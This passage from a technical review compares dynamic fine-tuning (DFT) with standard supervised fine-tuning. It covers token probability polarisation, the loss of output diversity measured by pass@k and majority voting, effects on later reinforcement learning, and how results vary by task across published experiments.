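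The model never trained on the 64 held-out examples, so neither loss acted directly on their tokens. Their probabilities changed only because the network generalised from other text. The result is therefore good evidence that DFT polarises a model's predictions, but it doesn't test the growth equation. Amplification also can't fully explain the changes. If training had only exaggerated the initial differences in probability, the rank correlation would have stayed at 1. It fell to about 0.8 along with the ordinary correlation, so a fair number of tokens must have changed rank.

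Wu and colleagues had earlier made a similar measurement on the training set, plotting a histogram of token probabilities before fine-tuning and after several kinds of it. SFT shifted the whole distribution upwards, mostly by raising the least likely tokens, and barely enlarged the highest-probability bin. DFT split the distribution into two peaks, with more tokens than before in both the highest and the lowest bins. Models trained by reinforcement learning showed the same tendency much more weakly, which fits the shared gradient. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a tall bin may still hold only a small share of tokens.

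### Why unlikely tokens lose ground

In the two-token equation, dp/dt is never negative, so the equation can explain why a demonstrated token's probability stays where it is, but not why it falls. The fall has to come from updates for other tokens. Some of these tokens compete at the same position, as "equals" does with "is". Others occur in different contexts and affect the demonstrated token's probability through the shared parameters.

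Suppose, as a rough illustration, that updates for other tokens lower a demonstrated token's log-odds at a steady rate of 0.05. SFT raises the log-odds of any rare token at a rate of almost 2, so the token's probability climbs until it reaches 0.975. DFT raises them at a rate of 2p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. At p = 0.01 this rate is only 0.02, so the probability falls, and the rate shrinks further as it does. The upward and downward rates balance at p = 0.026. Tokens that start above this level climb to 0.974, and those that start below it fall towards zero.

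A model of this kind has two peaks under DFT and one under SFT, as in the histogram. The position of the dividing line depends on the size of the drag, which nobody has measured and which surely varies from token to token. The drag can also have the opposite sign, because a technical term that is unlikely in one passage may be fairly likely in easier passages, and what the model learns from those can raise the term's probability everywhere. So an unlikely token may still be learned, but mostly from passages where it is more likely.

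Adam, the usual optimiser, does not remove the problem. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so it would largely undo the change if DFT only made every gradient ten times smaller. But DFT shrinks some tokens' contributions more than others, and Adam can't restore a token's share because it rescales the gradient after the contributions of all tokens in the batch have been added together. In a batch of nine tokens with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.01, the unlikely token contributes 52% of the total push on the demonstrated tokens' logits under SFT and 1.2% under DFT.

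An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the view that overall scale matters little. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and rescaled the DFT weights to average 1, either within each batch or within each response.

| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 23.54 |
| DFT, original weights | 35.89 |
| DFT, average weight of 1 in each batch | 35.77 |
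| DFT, average weight of 1 in each response | 37.45 |

The differences among the three versions of DFT are much smaller than DFT's lead over SFT, so most of that lead comes from the tokens' relative weights, which a larger learning rate cannot change.

### Are the neglected tokens worth learning?

Wu and colleagues found that the lowest bin of their histogram contained mainly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. They conclude that a model may do better if it is not trained to fit every token equally well, and compare this to teaching students the substance of a subject before the finer points of wording. They also cite a 2020 method for imitation learning from noisy demonstrations, based on the idea that data that are hard to fit are often mistakes. That method computes its weights from an earlier policy, whereas DFT computes them from the model being trained.

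This reading is plausible for many of the tokens to which DFT gives little weight. When "the" has a very low probability, the model usually assigns more probability to a different phrasing, and the choice of phrasing doesn't affect the answer. Dropping such tokens from the loss keeps the model from learning the style of whoever wrote the solutions.

But the word list is weak evidence for it. Commas and "the" are among the most common tokens in any English text, so they would appear near the top of a list drawn from almost any bin. The evidence would be stronger if they made up a larger share of the lowest bin than of the whole training set, but Wu and colleagues do not report that comparison. Some short words also affect more than style. In a mathematics solution, "let" often introduces a new variable or a substitution, and a model that never writes "let" at that point may be missing the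 idea that makes the solution work.

*InfoSFT* takes nearly the opposite view of unlikely tokens. It argues that low-probability demonstrations are often the ones that teach a model something new, while likely ones mostly refine what it can already do, and it criticises DFT for overlooking the unlikely ones. Xie and colleagues raise a similar concern about missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues partly concede the point, warning that DFT may suit hard examples and under-represented subjects poorly because their low starting probabilities reduce their weight.

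Both sides could be right about different tokens, and *InfoSFT* includes a derivation that shows what it would take to separate them. If q is the source's probability for the demonstrated token, the weight that brings the model closest to the source, for a fixed amount of movement away from the starting model, is proportional to

p · [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))].

The bracket is the same log-odds gap that appears in the growth equation for reverse KL. For example, two demonstrated tokens might both have a probability of 0.01 under the model, where the source would use the first, a turn of phrase, 2% of the time and the second, a drug name, 99% of the time. The formula gives the drug name 13 times as much weight. DFT gives both the same weight, because its weight depends only on p.

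One response per prompt is not enough to estimate q for either token. *InfoSFT* therefore replaces q with a constant, 0.93 by default, estimated from models' average confidence in their own correct answers. The resulting weight favours tokens of middling probability more than DFT does, but it too depends only on p, so the turn of phrase and the drug name get equal weight again. The weight also still vanishes as p approaches zero. A token with probability 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.0095, compared with 0.001 under DFT and 1 under SFT.

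## How much output diversity is lost?

A model that concentrates its probability on fewer tokens should produce more similar answers when sampled repeatedly on the same question. The apparent size of this effect depends on how researchers measure diversity and which model they compare against.

Some measures use the next-token distributions directly. Besides entropy, a common one is top-token confidence, the probability of the most likely token. When it is close to 1, sampling nearly always gives the same token. Other measures use the model's text. Distinct-4 is the share of four-token sequences that are unique, so it falls when phrases recur. Self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps with the model's other outputs, so a higher score means less variety. None of these measures accounts for text quality, and random words would score as very diverse on all of them.

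For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually report it alongside the average accuracy of the same samples. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems and method B solves the other 40%, and nothing in a problem shows which method it needs. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of three models would solve on average.

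| How often the model uses A and B | 1 sample (average accuracy) | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 52.0 | 93.3 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| 95%, 5% | 59.0 | 67.4 | 82.4 | 98.5 |
| 100%, 0% | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The most concentrated model has the best average accuracy and the worst pass@16. The averages of 52% and 60% are the expected accuracies from the earlier 60/40 example. The model in the middle row uses method B only 5% of the time but solves nearly every problem with 64 samples, so a low pass@16 does not prove that a model has lost method B altogether.

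Pass@k also rises when a model becomes more accurate, so it is most informative about diversity when the models compared have about the same average accuracy. Some successes among many samples are also lucky guesses, because usually only the final answer is checked.

### Entropy, confidence and distance from the start

Hu and colleagues tracked entropy, top-token confidence and the KL divergence from the starting model while fine-tuning on mathematics. Under DFT, confidence rose quickly and entropy fell sharply, while SFT kept higher entropy and lower confidence throughout the run. DFT also moved the model much further from its starting distribution than SFT did.

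Wang and colleagues, who introduced PriFT, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They measured entropy at every token of 64 held-out responses, and after DFT a large fraction of tokens had entropy close to zero. They also trained a model with DFT's weighting but computed the loss weights from a frozen copy of the starting model, and this model kept a broader range of entropies. In their experiment on medical questions, the KL divergence from the starting model grew fast under DFT, but with frozen weights it stayed close to SFT's.

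In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the parameters of Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning and found that DFT changed them less than SFT did. This need not conflict with the KL results, which came from other models and data. Small parameter changes can also have large effects on the output. For example, slightly enlarging the last layer's weights would scale up all the logits and sharpen every prediction.

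Low entropy is also harmless where only one token is correct, as in most steps of a calculation. We need to look at the model's answers to find out whether DFT removes useful alternatives.

### Average accuracy against pass@16

Wang and colleagues trained seven models on mathematics, then sampled 16 answers to each problem in five benchmarks at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Each cell gives average accuracy and then pass@16, in per cent.

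| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00 / 19.31 | 8.77 / 35.90 | 18.48 / 44.33 | 15.88 / 46.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct-1.5B | 18.50 / 49.56 | 9.08 / 39.49 | 18.96 / 43.78 | 21.74 / 52.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.10 / 57.25 | 17.84 / 50.28 | 31.41 / 54.23 | 31.38 / 63.71 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 16.17 / 47.45 | 12.82 / 42.99 | 20.57 / 45.31 | 19.59 / 49.34 |
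| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.95 / 64.12 | 23.54 / 55.52 | 35.89 / 53.86 | 39.65 / 68.62 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.87 / 66.40 | 23.22 / 55.03 | 36.36 / 57.41 | 36.65 / 63.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.47 / 57.96 | 22.44 / 55.80 | 32.54 / 54.32 | 32.75 / 63.03 |

Freezing the weights raised pass@16 the most on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 14.76 points over DFT. But that model's average accuracy also rose by nearly 4 points, so greater variety may not account for all of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gives a cleaner comparison because its average accuracy was practically the same with DFT and frozen weights, yet its pass@16 was 9.5 points higher with frozen weights. Frozen weights had the higher pass@16 on all seven models, although DFT had the higher average accuracy on three of them.

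Wang and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment with three random seeds. Pass@16 averaged 55.0% for DFT and 68.5% for frozen weights, each with a standard deviation of about 1 point. With the rescaled weights described earlier, the gap was still 10 to 14 points. Hu and colleagues also compared the two methods on four models, with a tenth as much training data and eight samples per problem. Frozen weights led DFT by 4.6 to 10.0 points on pass@8.

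The comparison between DFT and SFT is less one-sided. DFT had the higher pass@16 on five of the seven models, and the small gap in SFT's favor on Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly closed over the three seeds (55.0% against 55.3%). But DFT's lead in average accuracy, which was 8 to 14 points on every model, had mostly disappeared by 16 samples. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 64 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT started strongly but levelled off sooner than the other methods, like the concentrated models in the A and B example.

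Hu and colleagues found a clearer loss relative to SFT. DFT's pass@8 was 4 to 8 points below SFT's on three of four models and 2 points above it on the fourth, Qwen3-8B-Base. They also measured how often the most common of each model's eight answers to a problem was correct.

| Model | SFT, average | SFT, majority vote | DFT, average | DFT, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.98 | 33.57 | 29.64 | 32.42 |
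| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.92 | 30.23 | 25.02 | 28.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.86 | 42.18 | 35.93 | 38.02 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.41 | 42.16 | 42.14 | 45.79 |

Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then win without a majority. Voting added 6 to 8 points to SFT's accuracy but only 2 to 4 points to DFT's, which suggests that a DFT model tends to make the same mistake each time. On three of the four models, DFT had higher average accuracy than SFT but lower accuracy with voting.

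### Lost compared with what?

Pass@16 fell below the starting model's level on six of the seven models under DFT, and on the same six under SFT. Most of the loss relative to the starting model is therefore not specific to DFT.

Several researchers argue that ordinary SFT narrows a model's output. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, blame the log loss, because it pushes probability towards the one demonstrated answer and away from all alternatives. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on long reasoning traces and sampled up to 320 answers (k) to each problem in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The fine-tuned model did better than the starting model at small k but fell behind it at about k = 140. The competition has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the score by more than 3 points. On the average of four benchmarks at k = 32, the fine-tuned model scored 70.4% and the starting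 model 60.6%.

Liu and colleagues also coloured the tokens of one worked solution by the probability that each trained Qwen3-4B model gave them. SFT and DFT both raised the probability of most tokens across the solution, which Liu and colleagues call overconfidence. One solution is weak evidence, and the training may have made this result more likely, because they trained for up to eight passes over 3,000 examples, which encourages memorisation under either loss. With a single pass, Hu and colleagues found a large difference in confidence between the two methods.

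A fall in pass@16 can also have different causes under the two losses. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT lowered both pass@16 and average accuracy, the latter by 6.7 points, so the model became worse at the problems whether or not its outputs became less varied. DFT raised average accuracy by 6.5 points but lowered pass@16 by 9. This can happen only if correct answers become less evenly spread across problems, with more problems that the model solves nearly every time and more that it almost never solves. The entropy measurements are consistent with this.

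Whether DFT gives a lower pass@16 than SFT also depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ScaleQuest-Math, a set of problems and solutions written by a model from the same family. SFT raised pass@16 from 64.1% to 68.4%, while DFT lowered it to 62.7%. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a much smaller set of grade-school problems, lowered pass@16 with both methods, but DFT lowered it less, to 42.8% compared with 37.3% for SFT.

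Any baseline depends on the sampling settings, because a user can narrow a model's output without retraining it. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.0% accuracy in tests by Wang and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1, and 33.7% in tests by Hu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens every distribution, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. The benchmarks were much the same, but the prompts differed, so the sampling settings may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

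| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy (%) | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, temperature 1 | 20.95 | 23.54 | 35.89 |
| Hu and colleagues, temperature 0.7 and the top 80% | 33.72 | 33.86 | 35.93 |

DFT's lead over SFT shrank from 12.4 points to 2.1. The two teams also used different amounts of training data and different learning rates, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the smaller lead is what one would expect if DFT had already done most of the sharpening that the lower temperature does for the other two models. Some of DFT's gain in average accuracy may therefore be available by sampling an SFT model at a lower temperature, and that model would still have its alternative answers available to users who can draw many samples.

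Raising the sampling temperature might also undo some of the sharpening. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a model whose distribution had changed from q to q² would return to q at T = 2. A model that had sharpened much further would need a temperature high enough to bring back nonsense too. These teams sampled at temperatures of 0.7 or 1, so their results do not show how much of DFT's lost coverage a higher temperature would recover.

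### Human text as a baseline

The ideal baseline for measuring lost diversity is the variety in the source of the data, but that variety is unknown for written mathematics. For stories and articles, researchers can at least compare a model's text with human text, as they did for the predecessors of DFT.

In 2020, Pang and He saw signs of concentration when they compared greedy decoding with sampling from the 20 most likely tokens. When the task was to write questions about a passage, sampling cut the BLEU score of a model trained on log loss from 14.1 to 10.1. The score of a GOLD model, trained with one of the estimated rewards, fell only from 16.1 to 15.4. Sampling and taking the maximum give similar results when nearly all the probability is on one token. Pang and He presented this as an advantage, which it is for a task that needs one good question.

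The same property did a lot of harm in open-ended writing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base, a small pretrained model, to write stories from prompts, using log loss and the constant-reward version of GOLD, the one closest to DFT.

| Measure (%) | Log loss | GOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-4, unique four-token sequences | 84.28 | 46.98 |
| Repetition within the nearest eight tokens | 10.31 | 28.23 |
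| Mauve, similarity to human text | 56.42 | 15.44 |

Ji and colleagues attribute GOLD's results to concentration on very few modes. In their own method, TaiLr, a parameter γ sets the amount of probability weighting, from 0 (SFT) to 1 (DFT). TaiLr worked best for stories with very little weighting, at γ around 0.00001, where a token with probability 0.001 keeps 99% of its SFT weight. Quality fell quickly as γ approached 1.

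*MixCE* seems to give the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on three kinds of text and measured diversity as the average share of one- to four-token sequences within each text that were unique. The results below are for text sampled directly from GPT-2 large's probabilities.

| Text | Human text | Log loss | Mixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
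| WebText (web pages) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The mixed loss, which combines log loss with the term that DFT uses, lowered diversity on all three datasets. On WebText and WritingPrompts, this brought the model closer to human text, because GPT-2 trained on log loss was more varied than human text, though on WebText the mixed loss took diversity below the human level. On WikiText, diversity was above the human level with log loss and below it by the same amount with the mixed loss. The effect is in the same direction as in the DFT experiments and differs only in whether it is desirable. As with the artificial sources, some narrowing can help a model that starts out too varied.

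Narrower sampling again gave much the same benefit without a new loss function. When Zhang and colleagues sampled only the most likely tokens from the log-loss model and tuned the cut-off for each dataset, its diversity was 0.89, 0.84 and 0.86, almost exactly the human values.

These scores also measure a different kind of variety from pass@k. A model could write the same story every time and still score well on unique phrases, as long as no phrase repeated within the story. *MixCE* therefore shows little about how much its models' answers to the same prompt varied.

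### Reinforcement learning after a narrow start

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can reinforce only what the model produces. Common algorithms, such as GRPO and DAPO, sample several answers to each problem and compare their rewards. If all the answers fail, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that always used method A would therefore learn nothing from the problems that need method B.

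Three teams have tested DFT as a starting point for reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. Benchmarks and training differ between teams, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Team | Model | SFT, before → after | DFT, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.84 → 32.22 | 31.41 → 35.22 |
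| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.22 → 42.67 | 36.36 → 39.63 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 41.0 → 45.8 | 35.5 → 39.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 39.1 → 48.3 | 36.2 → 39.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 43.33 → 56.00 | 54.24 → 55.36 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.25 → 35.65 | 25.43 → 30.95 |

DFT scored higher than SFT in four of the six cases before reinforcement learning, but lower in five of the six afterwards. Reinforcement learning added 1 to 6 points to the DFT models' scores and 5 to 19 points to the SFT models' scores.

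Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores well has less left to gain. This is plausible for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, where all the starting points Chen and colleagues tried ended within 2 points of each other. It can't explain the results of Liu and colleagues, in which DFT started lower than SFT and still gained less. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the original models, those models reached 43.4% and 46.6%, so in their experiments DFT was a worse preparation than no fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues made repeated passes over a small dataset, which is a harder setting for DFT than the single pass Wang and colleagues used, but the DFT models gained little in both.

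Pass@16 scores after reinforcement learning are consistent with the explanation that variety was lost. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the score was 59.4% when starting from DFT and 70.2% when starting from either SFT or the version with frozen weights. DFT was also lowest on the smaller model, at 59.1%, compared with 61.6% for SFT and 66.0% for frozen weights.

The PriFT paper reports an improvement of up to 9.57 points after reinforcement learning. This figure is how much the average accuracy of the frozen-weights version of Qwen3-8B-Base rose during reinforcement learning, from 36.65% to 46.23%. The SFT model started lower and gained twice as much. After reinforcement learning, the frozen-weights model led DFT by 6.6 points and SFT by 3.6.

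More variety does not guarantee a better result, though. Chen and colleagues also tested GEM, a fine-tuning method that combines reverse KL with an entropy term to preserve diversity. On answers to AIME problems from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied answers, was 51.3 after DFT, 43.1 after SFT and 38.5 after GEM. The loss that includes reverse KL therefore produced the most varied answers, but after reinforcement learning the GEM model reached 32.7%, 3 points below SFT. Chen and colleagues think GEM encourages variety even at tokens where only one choice is right. Their own method, which encourages variety only where the model's top few tokens leave enough probability for others, reached 37.7%.

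## When does concentrating on likely tokens help, and when does it hurt?

DFT's largest gains are in mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of about 860,000 problems. They then sampled 16 answers per question at temperature 1 on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | DFT | DFT's lead over SFT |
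|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 | 4.69 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 | 8.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 | 13.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 | 13.53 |

DFT did better than SFT on every model, by the widest margin on the two Qwen models, which also had the best scores before fine-tuning. SFT sometimes lowered accuracy on the hardest questions. On AIME 2024, it cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%.

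Other teams have reproduced DFT's gain over SFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues measured 17.0% with SFT and 32.8% with the loss 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. Li, He and colleagues trained the same model with three random seeds using LoRA, which needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. They measured 15.4% with SFT and 32.3% with DFT, with standard deviations below 1 point.

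Better demonstrations narrow the gap between SFT and DFT but don't close it. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three passes on about 45,000 problems with correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. SFT reached 29.16% and DFT 38.19%. SFT gained 13 points over the starting model, compared with 2 in the main experiment, so either the main experiment's data or its single training pass must explain much of SFT's poor result there.

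DFT's lead over SFT is smaller on programming and visual mathematics than on text-only mathematics. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 57.6% after SFT and 62.3% after DFT on programming tasks in eight languages. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, a vision-language model scored 35.7% after SFT and 37.5% after DFT.

### Facts and puzzles the model does not know

Wu and colleagues also report a counterexample on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users with answers in Wikipedia. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Their explanation is that DFT reinforces outputs the model already assigns high probability, which doesn't help when the model hasn't learned the fact.

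Li and colleagues studied this dependence more widely, with 8 models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They roughly estimated how well a model's earlier training covered a task by averaging the probability the model gave to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. Their three main domains were mathematics, medical questions, and puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of ordinary characters. They chose the puzzles because they expected nothing similar in the pretraining text.

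| Task and model | Mean probability before fine-tuning | Score before | Log loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.76 | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 19.48 | 37.99 | 36.29 |
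| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 18.59 | 35.13 | 35.02 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Models trained with the loss 1 − p score 4 to 16 points higher on mathematics, score about the same on medicine, and solve none of the puzzles. The medical result is an average over ten benchmarks, some of which show large differences. On the medical part of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, all four models scored 3 to 14 points higher with 1 − p, though the scores imply that the test had only 78 questions. On one version of MedBullets, another exam-style test, both Llama models scored about 10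 points lower with 1 − p.

On the puzzles, 1 − p left the models worse than before. Li and colleagues also scored each answer's similarity to the right one on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, log loss raised this score from 44.9 to 82.5, while 1 − p lowered it to 10.15. LLaMA-3.1-8B also ended at exactly 10.15 under 1 − p, as would happen if both models gave the same fixed answer to every puzzle. Similarly, the limit theorem for DFT predicts that if a model can't tell from the drawing which letter comes next, expected accuracy is highest when it always writes the most common one.

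But a bad optimum can't be the whole explanation. Training on the puzzles with log loss gave the demonstrated tokens a higher average probability than training with 1 − p did, even though minimising 1 − p maximises that average. Training with 1 − p must therefore have stopped far from its optimum. This fits the long plateau that the growth equations predict for tokens whose probability starts near 0.01.

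The family (1 − p^α)/α includes losses between the two. On the puzzles, accuracy was highest at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell quickly as α approached 1. On mathematics, accuracy rose until about α = 1 and then stayed roughly level up to α = 10.

Languages that are rare in pretraining data are a less extreme case. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 95,000 instructions in seven such languages, including Telugu, Yoruba and Zulu, and tested them on general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Training with 1 − p improved both models' scores, but less than log loss did. LLaMA-3.1-8B went from 7.1% to 16.1% with log loss and to 11.5% with 1 − p. Qwen2.5-7B went from 7.7% to 16.2% with log loss and to 13.3% with 1 − p.

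### A strong model or unreliable demonstrations?

Li and colleagues call this pattern a model-capability continuum and support it with a theorem comparing how quickly the two losses raise expected accuracy at the very start of training. For a weak model, the theorem assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The weight p is then one divided by the vocabulary size, so the 1 − p loss makes almost no progress and log loss raises expected accuracy faster.

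For a strong model, the assumption concerns two tokens at each position, the true next token and the demonstrated one, which may differ. Their combined probability must be at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and below 0.95 often enough that the model still has something to learn. Under these conditions, 1 − p performs better. The proof also assumes that each context has only one true next token and that training can move every logit independently.

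The formulas behind the theorem show where the advantage comes from. Let y be the true token, d the demonstrated token and w the weight on the loss, which is 1 for log loss and p(d) for 1 − p. The expected accuracy at one position then improves at the rate

if d = y: w · p(y) · [(1 − p(y))² + Σ p(v)²], with the sum over all tokens except y;
if d ≠ y: w · p(y) · [Σ p(v)² − p(y) − p(d)], with the sum over all tokens.

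The first rate is never negative, so a larger weight is better and log loss always does at least as well as 1 − p. The second is negative whenever p(y) and p(d) add up to more than a half but less than 1. Training on the demonstrated token then does harm, and a smaller weight does less harm. The threshold of 0.55 ensures that this happens at most positions with a wrong demonstration. The whole advantage of 1 − p in the theorem therefore comes from demonstrated tokens that are wrong.

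Suppose a model gives the true token a probability of 0.6 and two other tokens 0.2 each.

| Demonstrated token | Change in expected accuracy, log loss | Change in expected accuracy, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| The true token | +0.144 | +0.086 |
| One of the other two | −0.216 | −0.043 |

At positions like this one, 1 − p does better only if more than a quarter of the demonstrated tokens are wrong. So besides being strong, the starting model has to be right fairly often when its prediction differs from the demonstrated token.

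An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this reading. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using the original labels and a version with some labels changed. Both models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning.

| Model and labels | Log loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original labels | 95.0 | 93.4 |
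| Qwen2.5-14B, some labels changed | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original labels | 91.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, some labels changed | 27.2 | 85.0 |

With correct labels, log loss gave better results even though the models were strong. With some wrong labels, its accuracy fell almost to 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. The drop is surprisingly large, because Li and colleagues describe the noise as small. If the right answer is still the most common label for similar questions, a model trained with log loss should still give it the highest probability. The experiment is therefore better evidence that 1 − p protects against wrong labels than of how much it protects.

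This also suggests a different reading of the continuum, in which a task's position depends on whether the data or the model is more reliable when they disagree. Li and colleagues place the clean version of the task at the weak end and the noisy version at the strong end, although the starting models are the same. In worked mathematics solutions, many unlikely tokens reflect only the choice of wording, but in factual answers they often carry the facts.

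### Instruction-following and refusals

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on about 140,000 general instructions with responses. They compared the resulting models using AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with 1 − p won 41.0% of comparisons against the one trained with log loss, after a correction for response length. It won 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion.

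They present this as a test in which only model size changes, but the learning rate also changed. It was 0.00005 for the smallest model, 0.000002 for the next and 0.000001 for the largest, a fiftyfold drop. A lower rate keeps both versions closer to the starting model, which could account for the near tie at 7 billion parameters but less easily explains the win for 1 − p at 14 billion. In mathematics, the lead of 1 − p also widened as models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, though the two largest were again trained with lower learning rates.

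AlpacaEval does not separately measure responses whose first token starts out unlikely, and there appears to be no published test of DFT on refusal data, where such tokens could be a serious problem. Refusals can start out unlikely after harmful fine-tuning. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), such fine-tuning cut the probability that a response opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. By the growth equations, DFT would take about six times as long as SFT to raise a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5.

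### Changing only the direction of the KL

Log loss and 1 − p differ in more than the direction of a KL divergence, so none of these results isolates the effect of direction. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test. It uses one model as both teacher and student, with the teacher's weights set to a slow-moving average of the student's. Only the teacher's prompt contains the demonstrated response. At each position in the demonstration, the student learns to match the teacher's next-token distribution.

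The method normally uses forward KL, but in one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Zhu, An and colleagues switched to reverse KL and changed nothing else. One task was to answer 400 questions about news from after the model's training cutoff, and the other was to call the right software tool with the right arguments for 97 test requests. The table shows accuracy in per cent under greedy decoding, along with their results for SFT and for an earlier method in which the student writes the training text itself.

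| Training | Text that training uses | News | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.50 | 34.02 |
| SFT | Demonstrations | 36.75 | 60.83 |
| Forward KL to the teacher | Demonstrations | 38.00 | 66.30 |
| Reverse KL to the teacher | Demonstrations | 11.00 | 55.67 |
| Forward KL to the teacher | Student's own responses | 10.25 | 55.67 |

Changing the direction of the KL divergence lowered the score by 27 points on the news questions, where the model could answer almost none of them at the start, and by about 11 points on tool use, where it already had some ability. Replacing SFT's one-hot target with the teacher's distribution raised the news score by only 1.25 points, a far smaller effect than changing the direction.

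DFT showed the same weakness on Natural Questions. A plausible common cause is the factor p(v), which appears in the gradients of both DFT and reverse KL. According to the growth equations, if the teacher gives a new fact a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001, reverse KL raises the student's probability about 11 times as fast as DFT would. By this reasoning, DFT should do even worse than reverse KL on the news questions, but Zhu, An and colleagues did not test DFT, and nobody else seems to have checked.

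The experiment also used a single model and kept the forward version's learning rate, although Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL's accuracy can vary greatly between training set-ups. The source of the training text, like the direction of KL, can block the learning of new facts. Forward KL scored only 10.25% on the news questions when the student wrote the training text, which Zhu, An and colleagues attribute to the student's early answers being mostly wrong.

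### Could sampling temperature explain the gains in mathematics?

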